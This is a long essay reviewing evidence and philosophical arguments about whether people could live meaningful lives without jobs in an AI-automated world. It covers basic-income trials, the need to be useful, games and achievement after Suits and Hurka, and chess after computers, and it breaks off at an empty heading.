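Hobbies are associated with better mental health in old age, and physical hobbies are also associated with healthier ageing. Caring for others has more mixed effects. Grandparents who babysit now and then tend to have better mental health, while those who are the main carers of their grandchildren are under more stress. In both America and China, the strain is greater for grandfathers than for grandmothers. An activity can therefore provide several of a job's latent benefits and still do harm if people do too much of it.

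Governments can also provide jobs. In 2001 most Gulf states employed more than 60 per cent of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed about 90 per cent. In Arab countries, public employees are happier and more satisfied with their lives than private employees. So people can evidently be content in jobs the market did not create. But the government jobs were more secure and paid better for lighter work, which may be the only reason people preferred them. To show that the job itself benefited people, researchers would have to compare public employees with citizens who received the same income without working.

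Many young people in the region preferred to stay unemployed and wait for a government post when they could have taken a private job. If they had needed only the routine and company of a job, a private one should have been enough.

The Civilian Conservation Corps, which employed young American men on conservation work during the Depression, provides better evidence that a job from the state can do lasting good. Aizer and colleagues found that taking part lengthened men's lives by about a year and raised their lifetime earnings by 4.6 per cent, although it had no effect on wages or employment in the short run. They found similar results in a randomised trial of Job Corps, a later programme of the same kind. But both programmes prepared young people for ordinary jobs, so they do not show how people would fare if they spent their whole lives in jobs the state created for them.

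### Depending on someone else's money

People who do not earn a living have to get money from another person or a government, which can give that person or government power over them. Chan and colleagues see this risk in marriages. Women with jobs were more likely than other women to leave unhappy marriages but no more likely to leave happy ones, as one would expect if some wives without an income stay only because they cannot afford to leave. Men were more distressed when they depended entirely on their wives' earnings than when both spouses earned about the same.

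The financial cost of leaving work may not appear for decades. When couples divorce after 50, women's standard of living falls by 45 per cent on average and men's by 21 per cent. Many of the women had given up jobs or promotions to raise children, and it was too late to make up the lost earnings.

Whole populations can be in a similar position. After oil prices collapsed in the 2010s, Gulf governments could no longer afford to be so generous. Citizens used to government salaries were reluctant to take private jobs, and many lacked the skills for them. When people objected to cuts in subsidies on necessities, the authorities often restricted public life and increased repression.

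Surveys of well-being are bad at detecting this kind of danger, because people can be powerless without feeling it. A wife with no income of her own may be very satisfied while her marriage is happy, and a citizen supported by oil money may be equally satisfied while the money lasts.

### Trials of regular cash payments

Chan and colleagues left out trials of basic income because most participants still had to work. But recipients in these trials are chosen at random, so the trials are better evidence than most comparisons between groups.

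*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on an American trial by the research organisation OpenResearch. For three years, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40, and the larger payment raised recipients' household income by about 40 per cent.

Recipients worked one or two hours a week less than the comparison group, and the share who had a job or were looking for one was 3.9 percentage points lower. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. Recipients spent more of the extra time on leisure than on anything else. The researchers found no increase in the time that recipients spent on childcare, exercise or improving themselves. Recipients' well-being was higher in the first year but then fell back to the comparison group's level.

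A German trial had a very different result. It gave 107 people 1,200 euros a month for three years from 2021, and researchers compared them with 1,580 others. All were between 21 and 40, lived alone and had modest incomes. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) found that the payments improved mental health by 0.31 standard deviations, life satisfaction by 0.43 and sense of purpose by 0.25. Recipients slept more, felt more in control of their lives and spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends. On average, 91 per cent of the overall benefit remained 6 and 18 months after the payments stopped.

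The German recipients mostly kept their jobs. In *Basic income and labor supply*, Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025) used official records and found no change in the share of people employed, though they could not rule out a change of up to five percentage points in either direction. Recipients reported working about 1.3 fewer hours a week, and slightly more of them took up training or education.

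Part of the German benefit came from a decline in the comparison group, whose life satisfaction and sense of purpose both fell during the trial. They knew they had missed out on 43,200 euros, so some may have been disappointed. Bohmann and colleagues checked for this and thought it an unlikely explanation. The disappointment would also have to last a long time to explain a difference four and a half years after the draw.

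It is harder to explain why the American payments did so little for well-being. Bohmann and colleagues point out that the American recipients lived in households of three people on average, so the money had to support more people and the recipients had less say over how to spend it. Germany also has nearly universal health insurance and a stronger welfare state. But the trials differ in too many ways to show which of these differences mattered, and the German estimates are much less precise because that trial had only 107 recipients.

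The German trial is better evidence about having a job without depending on it than about living without one. WU Vienna's *Basic Income* (2026) quotes Susann Fiedler, one of the researchers, as saying that even the option of leaving "changes how people experience their work". An employee who can afford to quit can refuse a bad shift or ask for a better one, but that advantage would mean little to someone without a job.

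Chan and colleagues conclude that payments such as a basic income would fall well short of what people need, partly because money cannot replace the latent benefits of a job. In the German trial, the money did give people a stronger sense of purpose. But recipients kept their jobs and the latent benefits that came with them, so the trial cannot show what the same money would have done for them without those benefits.

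### People who never had a career

The contentment of retirees is a poor guide to how young people who have never worked would fare without jobs. Retirees have usually worked for decades. A retired nurse can tell people what she used to do, may still see friends from the ward, and feels that she has earned her rest. A 22-year-old man who has never had a job has none of these advantages. Chan and colleagues also cite evidence that unemployment may leave deeper psychological scars on people who go through it when young.

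Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes largely from modern industrial societies, whose pensions, welfare systems and ideas of a respectable life developed around employment. They also did not study people who save hard to retire early. Even they would be an imperfect guide to a post-labour world. Early retirees leave their jobs by choice with much of their lives ahead of them, but they have still had careers, and people who spend years planning to escape work are unusually likely to enjoy being free of it.

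People who win a fortune before starting a career would be a closer match for people in a world where AI does most work, since they are selected by chance and have no working life to look back on. But a young winner's friends would still have jobs, so she might take one for company or to avoid explaining what she does all day. Both reasons would be weaker if hardly anyone she knew had a job.

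## Whether people need to be useful to others

The fourth step in the argument for decay is that people need to contribute to the lives of others. A person with plenty of money and good friends may still wonder whether anyone would be worse off without her. People who believe in this need often treat having a purpose, making a contribution, being recognized for it, and being needed as the same thing.

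A man who spends his evenings alone learning Bach's cello suites has a purpose, because he finds the goal worth years of effort, but he helps nobody. A woman who gives money anonymously to a clinic makes a contribution, because some patients end up better off than they would have been without it, but she gets no recognition. A famous fund manager may get recognition while contributing nothing. The only doctor on a remote island is needed, because her patients would go without treatment if she left. A doctor in a large city may do just as much for the patients she sees, but she isn't needed in the same way, because the hospital would hire someone else if she resigned.

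### Whether the goods of work require pay

In *The goods of work (other than money!)*, the philosophers Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog name four things besides income that people get from work: excellence, social contribution, community and social recognition. They use examples to show that a person can have some of these without the others. The young Marx pursued excellence by working on difficult ideas, though he was lonely, lacked recognition and doubted that his work would ever help anyone. A lonely gravedigger can see that society depends on her work even if it brings her none of the other three goods. Workers who make cheap decorations may have a strong community even though what they make is trivial.

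Gheaus and Herzog think people now find these goods mostly in paid work because it takes up so much of their time. Someone with a full-time job and small children has few hours left to master an instrument or run a club. People without jobs would have those hours. Gheaus and Herzog accept that a basic income would greatly weaken the case for making jobs supply these goods, since people could afford to look for them elsewhere.

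None of the four goods strictly requires a wage. Excellence takes long practice, which an amateur can do. Much of the care that people give each other is unpaid, while some highly paid work does harm. Gheaus and Herzog define community as doing things together on fairly free and equal terms, and they think a boss's power over employees who can't afford to leave seriously threatens it. Volunteers may find community more easily because they are free to leave.

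Recognition is the benefit of work that is hardest to separate from pay. Gheaus and Herzog say that paid employment gives most people by far the most opportunities for it, and the men in the refugee-camp experiment felt more valued at home only when they had earned the money they brought back. But pay brings esteem only where people treat it as a sign of merit, and it can be a misleading sign. The philosopher Michael Sandel, quoted in Noema's *The Quest For Contributive Justice*, attributes much present-day resentment to the prestige of people who manage money rather than produce valuable goods. Without wages, people might get better at noticing who had helped them, or they might admire whoever owned the machines.

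*Good Work* criticises Gheaus and Herzog for treating contribution as one good among several. It argues that, in most cases, people want work and the chance to develop themselves through it only if they want part of their lives to be about the good of others. But it also holds that contributing makes work good only for people who care about contributing. Needs in Wiggins's sense don't depend on what a person cares about, so if *Good Work* is right, contribution isn't a universal need, and the cellist might be missing nothing.

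### Giving support as well as receiving it

The philosopher Kimberley Brownlee thinks the need to be useful to others is universal. In *Ethical Dilemmas of Sociability*, Brownlee (2015) writes that to be human is to want "to be needed, to be dependable, and to be depended upon". According to Collins's review of the same title, her later book *Being Sure of Each Other* argues that people have a right both to support those who love them and to be supported by them. In *The Lonely Heart Breaks*, Brownlee (2016) describes two ways of wronging someone as a contributor. One is to deny her enough scope to contribute, as a care home might by never letting a resident even lay a table. The other is to misvalue her, as her children might by asking for her advice and never listening to it.

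A society could unintentionally deny people the chance to contribute by having machines do everything first. It is less clear whether this would seriously harm them. Brownlee cites the damage done by loneliness and solitary confinement, but prisoners in solitary have no company at all, so their breakdowns cannot show that they suffer from having nobody to help. Better evidence would come from people who have loving company and good care but no chance to give anything back. Some frail old people are in this position, and researchers could offer a random half of them somebody to help, such as a child learning to read.

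Brownlee claims that contributing is central to being human, but she also allows that a willing recluse may flourish, provided he keeps the ability to connect with others. Such a recluse can live well while supporting nobody, which is hard to reconcile with her claim. Collins points out that the celebrated loners in the book, such as Henry David Thoreau, had friends or companions, so they may have supported somebody.

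Even if people need to support others, they may not have a right to the chance to do so. Valentini (2016), in *What's wrong with being lonely?*, agrees that a good life requires meaningful relationships, but argues that people have a right to them only in a narrow set of cases. The same doubt applies to helping others, since a man with flu doesn't owe his neighbour the chance to nurse him.

Being needed is also a strange thing to want for its own sake, because it means someone would go without if you stopped helping. A good doctor, for example, doesn't hope for an epidemic. Parents may be sad when their children no longer depend on them, but most would be sadder if the children never managed alone. Parents can also still matter to a grown-up daughter without being useful to her, as when she needs nothing from them but rings every Sunday.

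### Mattering

Rebecca Goldstein's *The Mattering Instinct* treats the wish to matter as the deeper one. Goldstein, a philosopher and novelist, explained her theory to the political scientist Yascha Mounk in *Rebecca Goldstein on Why Humans Need to Matter*. She defines mattering as deserving attention. She argues that people, like other living things, have to put their own survival first, so they give themselves a huge amount of attention. But humans also evolved an ability to understand other minds, and when they apply it to themselves, they realise that they are not the most important thing in the universe. They then try to deserve the attention they can't help giving themselves.

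Goldstein describes four ways people try to matter. Some believe that a god or another higher presence created them for a purpose. Others want to matter to other people, to meet a standard of excellence, or to matter more than their rivals do. Being useful is an obvious way to matter to other people, but it has little to do with the other three. A nun who believes God made her for a purpose could still believe it if machines did all the nursing. So if Goldstein is right, people need to matter, and being useful is one of several ways to meet that need.

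The psychologist Jonathan Haidt is gloomier in his endorsement of Goldstein's book, predicting that the "crisis of mattering will explode" as technology frees people from needing one another, and that a universal basic income will not help. He may be right about people who want above all to matter to others, but an endorsement is not evidence. Horgan (2026) reports in *The Upside and Downside of Our Longing to Matter* that Goldstein herself worries about societies where only the rich, powerful and famous seem to matter and most people feel like nothing. This can happen whether or not people have jobs.

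Mounk asked whether the wish to matter might be a mistake. The Stoics taught people to play their part without caring about their standing. He suggested that people may grow happier in old age because they have accepted that they won't leave much of a mark. Goldstein replied that mattering doesn't have to mean leaving a mark, and that severely depressed people say they don't matter. But depression may cause that belief rather than result from it.

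Her theory is also hard to test. She says she has asked people about it for more than four decades and has yet to meet anyone who doesn't fit. But she counts even a yogi's struggle to overcome his ego as his way of mattering. If giving up the wish to matter counts as pursuing that wish, it is hard to see who could be a counterexample.

### Whether people want jobs because they have known nothing else

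The British politician Chuka Umunna said that when people lose work, "the meaning and purpose of life are taken away" (quoted in Lewis, 2018, *Beyond the work-centred society*). The philosopher Michael Cholbi thinks people say such things because they cannot picture an alternative. He argues in *The Desire For Work As An Adaptive Preference* (2018) that governments planning for a world with less work should therefore give the desire for jobs less weight than other desires.

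An adaptive preference is one that people form to fit the limited options they have under unjust conditions. If a society bars women from universities, many of them may lose interest in going, but their indifference is a poor reason to keep the ban. Adjusting to one's options isn't irrational in itself. When someone's favourite café closes, it makes sense for them to stop wanting to eat there. Cholbi therefore looks for two further signs of an adaptive preference. One is that the alternatives have become unthinkable to people, who know that others choose them but feel they are "not for them". The other is that people judge what they have more favourably overall than their judgements of its details support.

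He finds all of this in the desire for work. Most people must take jobs to live decently, often for poor pay and under bosses who restrict their freedom. Few seriously consider living without a job. They also value work in general while disliking much of what it involves. In a 2008 survey, 51 per cent of American workers were satisfied with their jobs as a whole, yet fewer than half were "very satisfied" with any of six aspects: hours, training, health benefits, pensions, retirement age and income. In a later RAND Corporation survey, at least two-thirds of workers said their conditions did not match what they wanted, but four in five found their work meaningful in some way.

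These surveys don't show that workers are irrational. It is easier to be satisfied than very satisfied, so the 2008 figures may not conflict. The six aspects also leave out most of what Gheaus and Herzog think people value in work. A care worker may resent her hours and pay but love the residents and know she is good with them. If she wants to keep her job, her preference follows from how she feels about the details of the job, including ones the survey didn't cover.

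A lack of alternatives also doesn't show that a preference is mistaken. A man who grew up where everyone spoke Welsh may love the language for good reasons. Cholbi's argument is at most a reason to give less weight to the polls in which most Americans said that people need jobs.

In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, Scripter (2026) discusses the philosopher John Danaher's view that nothing about paid work makes it the only place to find excellence, contribution, community and status. Scripter accepts that there may be plenty of other sources of meaning, but argues in reply that people build their lives around particular ones and can't simply swap them for others. If a sixty-year-old translator loses her profession to a machine, a gardening club won't replace it, even if gardening is just as worthwhile.

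Scripter writes about a period when many people have lost their jobs and many others still have them. Cholbi also expects such a period to be painful, and wants governments to prepare people for it with shorter working weeks, earlier retirement and schools that put less emphasis on careers. The two views are compatible, because the translator's loss may be real and her granddaughter may still be better off for never having learned to want a career.

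Cholbi's argument about jobs would be much harder to apply to the desire to be useful, because he would have to show that unjust conditions produced that desire too. Many retired people could spend every day on themselves but choose to volunteer. They have the alternative that Cholbi says workers lack, although a lifetime in a society that prizes work may have shaped their choice.

### When a machine could do it better

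Suppose Ruth has flu, and her friend Tom comes round to make her soup, even though she owns a robot that makes better soup than he does. If soup is all she wants, Tom contributes nothing by cooking, and he may even leave her slightly worse off. But she may also be glad that he gave up his evening to ask how she slept and listen to her answer. His attention is a separate good from the soup, and the robot can't provide it, because she values that it comes from him.

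So Tom can still make a real contribution, but no longer by feeding Ruth. If he let the robot cook and sat with her, she would have better soup and more of his company. His cooking makes sense only if it adds something else, perhaps because she likes to hear someone in the kitchen or because the recipe was his mother's. Tom can't create such reasons just by wanting to be useful. If Ruth would prefer the robot's soup and eats his to spare his feelings, she is doing him a favour.

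Machines may also compete for the attention. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), host Spencer Greenberg recalls a friend telling him that she still preferred talking to him about her problems over talking to an AI, but that this wasn't true of all her friends. Tom's visit would likewise become replaceable if Ruth stopped caring whether the visitor was Tom.

Suppose Tom's soup is exactly as good as the robot's, and Ruth would have switched the robot on if he hadn't come. He still feeds her, but he contributes nothing if a contribution has to leave someone better off than they would otherwise have been. The same puzzle arises without robots. When a lifeguard pulls a child out of the sea while a second lifeguard is running to help, the parents are right to thank her, even though the child would have lived anyway. But if she had pushed a faster colleague aside to make the rescue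 herself, she would have been risking the child's life for her vanity. Help is still worth something when a backup was available, but the backup weakens the reason to offer it.

Machines would also replace people more completely than a human backup does. A hospital can replace any one of its doctors, but it still needs some, and a doctor who gives up a shift to a colleague can be useful elsewhere. If machines treated every patient better than people could, the hospital would need no doctors, and a doctor who left might not be needed anywhere else either.

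### Shallow and deep redundancy

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes two degrees of human redundancy. Under shallow redundancy, machines have taken over people's jobs, but people still have plenty to do for themselves and one another. Bostrom is more interested in deep redundancy, the problem created by a "post-instrumental" condition in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, gives some of Bostrom's examples. Tiny robots could keep people fit while they slept, and AI could edit new skills directly into their brains, so even exercise and study would be pointless as means to an end.

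The fifth step of the argument for decay, that a post-labour world removes the chance to contribute, is false under shallow redundancy. A father with no job can still teach his son to swim, and the son would be worse off if he didn't. Bostrom considers shallow redundancy a relatively superficial problem, and thinks a culture that educated people for leisure could solve it. The fifth step is much closer to true under deep redundancy, because the son could acquire the skill overnight. The father could then contribute only things that have to come from him, such as his company.

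Bostrom doubts that a good life has to include producing anything of value. According to Hammerton, he concedes that people in a world where AI does most work would lack something essential to a meaningful life if the philosopher Thaddeus Metz is right that meaning requires bringing about good and not just admiring it. Bostrom asks why it wouldn't be enough to love and appreciate the good that already exists. He also suggests that immense pleasure and beauty might make up for any loss of meaning. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never shows how to weigh pleasure and beauty against meaning, so readers can't tell whether they would make up for the loss.

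### Whether people can invent ways to be useful

AI executives tend to be relaxed about this. Life & Letters (2026), a University of Texas magazine, quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying that future jobs may look as "fake" to us as ours would to a subsistence farmer, but will feel "incredibly important and satisfying" to those who do them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei similarly says that hunter-gatherers might have thought our lives meaningless because we don't hunt.

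They are right that people are bad at judging unfamiliar ways of life. But when people stopped hunting, they went on growing food, nursing the sick and teaching children, and others depended on them. The comparison therefore supports optimism about shallow redundancy but is little evidence about deep redundancy. A job is also not fake just because a farmer would find it baffling. An air traffic controller's work would baffle him, but it benefits passengers. If a future job helps nobody, though, its holder may mistakenly feel important.

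That feeling would probably last only as long as the mistake did. Suppose a government employs a man to check forms that no one will ever read. He may be content for years, but if he learned the truth, he would have reason to feel that someone had made a fool of him. The refugees who recorded what their neighbours were doing believed aid organisations would use the information, so their enthusiasm doesn't show that people enjoy work they know is pointless.

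People can happily adopt goals they know to be arbitrary, as golfers do when they try to get a ball into a hole. Bostrom calls this artificial purpose. It may be enough for someone who wants something to strive for, but reaching the goal doesn't make the golfer useful to anyone.

In the podcast, Bostrom suggests how people might become useful again. If you care about a friend, and she wants you to do something yourself, you have a real purpose, because no machine can do it for you. She could even give you a purpose by coming to want such a thing. Greenberg gives the example of a wedding speech. If a guest lets an AI write it, the couple may be disappointed however good it is, because they wanted him to give it some thought.

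Bostrom admits that the bare version of this is "a bit hokey". If the friend only pretends to want something, she is humouring you. If she has really come to want it, you do make her better off, and it shouldn't matter that she began for your sake. A mother may become interested in football to please her son and end up longing to see him play. But if she wants him to play only because it gives him something to do, and he plays only because she wants it, both could stop and neither would lose anything. At least one of them has to care about the football itself, or about sharing it.

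Traditions often meet that condition. As Bostrom says, people who sent robots to perform their ancestors' rituals would not be keeping the tradition going. Such practices also make people answerable to one another. In *A post-work world would be a solipsistic nightmare*, the philosopher B. Scot Rousse fears that people would lose this without work. He draws on Martin Heidegger's account of the carpenter, whose hammer and wood already refer to the person who will use the shelf. But people can be answerable without having a job. An alto who skips rehearsals knows she is letting down the rest of the choir, even though a recording would sound better than the choir does.

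All of these ways of being useful depend on somebody wanting a particular person to take part, so they are hard to find for a man with no family, friends or congregation. Today an employer who has never met him may still want his labour, and customers who will never learn his name may benefit from it.

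## Purpose without necessity: games, crafts and achievement

Golfers may spend years getting better at a game they know is arbitrary, and nobody depends on the result. If their effort is still worthwhile, people could have worthwhile things to do even in a world where machines met everyone's needs, but they would have far fewer if golf is only a pleasant way to pass the time.

The philosopher Bernard Suits took up this question in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a comic dialogue based on Aesop's fable. In the fable, the grasshopper plays all summer while the ants store food, and he has nothing to eat in winter. Suits's Grasshopper is starving too, but he defends his choice to play by explaining what games are.

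### What a game is

Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles", rejecting Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that games share only loose resemblances. In *From golf to Grand Theft Auto, why do we love playing games?*, Thomas Hurka (2019) divides this definition into three parts. A game has a goal that people could reach without playing it, such as getting a ball into a hole or standing on top of a mountain. Its rules forbid the easiest ways of reaching that goal, so golfers may not carry the ball and climbers may not take a helicopter. The players accept the rules willingly because they want to reach the goal by following them.

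Willingness matters because many people face extra difficulty without playing a game. In *Games and the Good*, written with John Tasioulas, Hurka gives the example of a farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine. The farmer isn't playing a game, since he would use a machine if he had one. The Marginalian (2026) quotes Suits as saying that it is irrational to add needless obstacles to anything except a game. For example, a surgeon who operated with one hand to make the job more interesting would endanger the patient.

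### Suits's utopia

Suits imagined a world in which machines do all the work, have solved people's personal problems and have answered every scientific question. Nobody there has to do anything, so people do only what they value for its own sake. *Homo Ludens* (Kontos, 1981), a review of Suits's book, describes two of the inhabitants. One gets bored after ten years of travelling and lying in the sun and takes up carpentry, although the machines supply every house anyone wants. The other works on a scientific problem whose answer he could look up, much as people do a crossword when the solution will be in tomorrow's paper. Both have chosen a slow route to something they could have at once, so by Suits's definition both are playing games.

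Suits went further and claimed that games are what would make life there worth living. He thought art, science, morality and even love and friendship depend on people lacking something, so they would disappear when scarcity ended and return only once people had games to win and lose. This is hard to believe, because a grandmother who has everything she wants can still enjoy her grandson's company without trying to overcome anything. Hurka, who admires the book, thinks games are only one good thing among several.

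*Are there really games in Utopia?* (Erspamer and Ridge, 2021) argues that Suits's book also contains a contradiction. Suits requires the rules of a game to make players less efficient, and he defines efficiency as using as little as possible of a limited resource. Nothing is limited in his utopia, so nobody there can be inefficient, and therefore nobody can play a game. Erspamer and Ridge suggest adopting Hurka's amendment, which defines games by their difficulty instead. A hole-in-one is still difficult for someone whose machines could put the ball in the hole instantly.

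Suits ends the book with a doubt of his own. One of the Grasshopper's disciples objects that not everyone likes games and that people want a purpose. The Grasshopper then foresees his utopia falling as its people decide that lives spent on games are scarcely worth living and begin to treat their carpentry and research as necessary for human survival. He also has a recurring dream in which he persuades people, one after another, that everything they do is really a game, and each of them ceases to exist.

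Deborah Vossen, who teaches courses on what sport reveals about life, has tried to escape this choice between "oblivion or delusion". She proposes that people in utopia play games whose goal is to bring everyone into the absorbed state of being "in the zone" (Research Outreach, 2020). Players would then be useful to one another, but only if absorption is worth helping people reach, and absorption alone may not be, since a person can be completely absorbed in a slot machine.

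Suits offered the fall of utopia as a vision and gave no evidence that most people would react that way. Many retirees are content with hobbies that nobody needs them to pursue, although most of them can look back on a working life.

### Why difficulty might be good in itself

Hurka thinks people admire great game players, and feel proud of how they themselves played, because playing well is a difficult achievement. Fun is the obvious reason to play games, but he argues that it can't explain this admiration or pride. On his view, difficult achievements are good in themselves, at least when their aims aren't evil. Tying a shoelace is no achievement unless a disability makes it hard, and building a successful business is a greater achievement than making one sale.

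In *Games and the Good*, Hurka finds further support in Nozick's experience machine. He argues that if life on the machine is worse than ordinary life, this is largely because its users are disconnected from reality. A woman on the machine may believe she is climbing Everest when she is not. She therefore lacks both knowledge, which requires her beliefs to match the world, and achievement, which requires her to make the world match her aims.

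Hurka offers a simple model of how much an achievement is worth. Each goal a person reaches, other than by luck, counts for one unit, plus one more for every other goal she reached as a means to it. Suppose a climber has to cross a glacier and set up a high camp before she can reach a summit. To cross the glacier, she has to find a route and fix ropes, and to set up the camp, she has to carry up food and pitch a tent. These four small goals count for one unit each, the glacier and the camp for three each, and the summit for seven, for a total of 17. Seven unconnected goals would be worth only seven. If a storm traps her in the high camp, she still gets ten units but not the seven for the summit.

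The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how an activity can have value that doesn't come from its goal. Standing on a mountain is worth very little in itself. But the model needs some limit, since the climber could otherwise raise her score by leaving the tent behind and making a second trip for it. The model also leaves out brute strength. Hurka admits he can't easily say why people admire weightlifters but not the winners of pie-eating contests.

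Hurka adds that it is good to love something for the quality that makes it good. A golfer who plays only for prize money still has the good of achieving something difficult, but one who also loves the difficulty has a second good. Pete Rose, a baseball player disliked for how far he would go to win, seems to have had both. Near the end of a 1975 World Series game, he told an opposing coach that, win or lose, they were in the greatest game ever played.

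Other philosophers think Hurka puts too much weight on succeeding at difficult things. Tasioulas, in his half of the same work, argues that the main good in games is play, and C. Thi Nguyen, in *Defending Games*, argues that games can be valuable in many ways, including as aesthetic experiences. The disagreement would matter a great deal in a world where people had little to do but play, because few people are excellent at anything. Two old friends who play cards badly every Thursday achieve little by Hurka's standard, but they may already have what Tasioulas considers the best that games can offer.

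### The achievement gap and the utopia of games

People now find many of their achievements at work, and automation could take these away even from those who keep their jobs. Danaher and Nyholm call this loss an achievement gap in *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap*. They judge an achievement by how valuable the result is, how much of it was due to the person rather than luck, how much effort or sacrifice the person put in, and whether the person acted voluntarily.

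Suppose a team of engineers used to design cars, but now a program designs them and the team assembles the parts by following its instructions. The cars may be better, but the engineers contribute less to them and have fewer problems to solve. Someone who only maintains the machines is more like a member of a band's road crew, whose work matters although the band gives the performance. People who direct the machines keep more of the credit, but Danaher and Nyholm expect those jobs to go mostly to a small elite. They also note that even the designers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, did not work out its winning moves.

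An achievement gap at work would be less serious if people could fill it elsewhere. But Danaher doubts that automation would stop at paid work. *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher, 2019) argues that present-day employment is a bad system and that people should welcome its end. Danaher also thinks machines capable of ending it would be better than people at making discoveries and relieving suffering, which many people would hope to do with their freedom.

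*Automation and Utopia* (Danaher, 2019) considers two responses. People could merge with machines to keep up with them, but this would be risky and might draw them back into the working life Danaher wants them to escape. He prefers what he calls a virtual utopia, in which people leave the important tasks to machines and devote themselves to family, friends and games. Most of this could take place without a virtual reality headset. Vector's review of the book explains that he means a world full of meaningful interactions between people, with relatively little at stake.

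Danaher argues that a world where AI does most work would suit craftspeople especially well. A furniture maker who has to earn a living may skimp on a joint to finish a chair by Friday. Without that pressure, she could make the chair as well as she knew how. But customers also help maintain her standards, and she might stop caring whether her chairs wobbled if nobody was ever going to sit on them.

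Danaher is also optimistic about what people would do with their time, and cites basic-income experiments in which recipients invested in themselves and their families. The American trial of $1,000 a month gives him less support, since recipients did not spend more time improving themselves. But he also argues, drawing on the philosopher Brian O'Connor, that idleness can be a free way of life, because idle people don't have to shape themselves to suit an employer or a market.

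### When nothing is at stake

Many people would think a life of games lacked something, however skilled the players, because nobody would be worse off if they failed. Hurka agrees. He thinks Nelson Mandela deserves more admiration than Tiger Woods because Mandela's achievement also did great good. In his view, an activity is itself better when it helps produce something good. People in Suits's utopia could practise every technique of farming or medicine, but they would not have the further good of feeding or curing anyone.

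This good requires somebody to be hungry or ill. The philosopher G. E. Moore argued similarly that compassion is better when the pain is real, but that nobody should want more pain so that there can be more compassion. Hurka therefore thinks a utopia of games could be better overall than any world in which people still had to do useful work, because its inhabitants would lose this one good but would no longer suffer from hunger or diseases such as malaria.

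Danaher adds that people may have a duty to leave some work to machines. If self-driving cars were safer than human drivers, someone who insisted on driving for the satisfaction of it would endanger others. This argument applies only where machines do better and a person's efforts would interfere with them, so it doesn't apply to baking bread at home.

Knell and Rüther (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work*, accept that automation would create an achievement gap but reject the utopia of games. They propose that people should find meaning in various kinds of social work and in appreciating what is true and beautiful. The first part of this proposal depends on their assumption that AI cannot be conscious or feel real empathy, so some caring work would always need a person. They also admit they have not settled whether appreciating a symphony gives life as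 much meaning as writing one.

The other common objection is that players would withdraw from other people. Danaher invites it by opening with Japan's *hikikomori*, the roughly half a million young people who have shut themselves away at home. He says he doesn't recommend their way of life, and that jobs now keep many people from their families and friends. He is probably right that games need not isolate anyone. But his definition of a game doesn't require other players, so whether people in his utopia had company would depend on which games they chose.

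### Games and the experience machine

A life of games is usually unlike life on the experience machine, though both offer excitement without consequences. Suppose Amina plays chess online with a man in Lisbon. She knows she is playing a game, she chooses her own moves, and if she wins, she has really beaten someone who was trying to beat her. A woman on the experience machine who seems to win the same game has no opponent and has made no moves.

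The same is true of two friends who climb a virtual mountain together. They know the mountain isn't real, but each has to rely on the other to find the route. The skill they develop is real, as Danaher points out, and so is their friendship.

Some games do come closer to the machine. If the man in Lisbon were really a program that let Amina win, she would believe she had achieved something when she had not. If she knew she was playing a program, she could still achieve something by beating it, though she would have nobody to share the evening with.

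The thought experiment is limited evidence that people value contact with reality as such, because they might refuse the machine for other reasons, such as missing their children or distrusting whoever runs it. Even someone who does value contact with reality has no reason to object to games merely because they are games.

### Practices, paid and unpaid

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's idea of a practice lets us ask what is good about an activity without first asking whether it is a job. Mardosas (2024), in *Meaningful Work, Post-Work, and Contemporary Aristotelianism*, explains that a practice is an established cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence, through which people develop their abilities. MacIntyre's examples include farming, medicine, music, architecture and football.

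People take part in a practice for the sake of goods internal to it, though they may also get external goods such as money. MacIntyre illustrates the difference with an adult who bribes a child with sweets to play chess. The child has every reason to cheat while she cares only about the sweets, but once she cares about playing well, cheating would defeat her purpose.

An activity can be a practice whether or not anyone pays for it. A nurse and an unpaid cellist may both be engaged in a practice, while a worker who repeats a single movement all day may not be. Mardosas concludes that a person could flourish in a life of good work or in a life without work, provided it was full of practices. The philosopher Andrea Veltman, whom he discusses, sees only a slim chance of living well without meaningful work, but she thinks a few hours of it a day, or a few days a week, might be enough.

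Practices also partly address the worry about isolation, because they are cooperative by definition. A cellist who practises alone still learns from teachers, plays music that others wrote and tries to meet standards that other musicians would recognise. A private game that its inventor never tells anyone about lacks these connections to other people, so it isn't a practice, though it may be a game in Suits's sense.

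Matthew Sinnicks, another philosopher in this tradition, distinguishes practices that mainly serve a community, such as care work, from those that mainly cultivate excellence, such as arts and sports. The distinction matters if machines do most of the work, because a machine that cared for patients better than any nurse would remove much of the reason for nursing, while one that played the cello beautifully would leave the practice of playing the cello much as it was.

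### Chess after computers

People still play chess, and clearly don't find it pointless, even though computers have been better at it for almost thirty years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, and a program on an ordinary phone can now beat any human player. Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022. That figure overstates how many people play, since many accounts are idle. Lockdowns and a popular television drama had also recently brought in many newcomers.

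Suits's definition helps explain why. Nobody needs the pieces to end up in checkmate, so a machine that gets them there more reliably has not taken over anything useful. Tournament rules forbid players to consult a program, just as the conventions of climbing rule out a helicopter. Players also study with programs, which has helped them improve.

Most players had little to lose, because a club player in 1990 already knew that thousands of people could beat her. The best players had more at stake. Danaher and Nyholm recount how Lee Sedol, who had won eighteen world titles at Go, lost to AlphaGo by four games to one in 2016. When he retired in 2019, he explained that even if he became number one, he would not be at the top. He had apparently wanted to be the best player, human or machine, and a rule against using computers could not make him that.

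The popularity of chess shows that people will keep striving at something a machine does better. But chess is a pastime for nearly everyone who plays it, and most players also have jobs or schoolwork. Its popularity therefore doesn't show whether chess and activities like it could fill a whole life.

### When the result is the point

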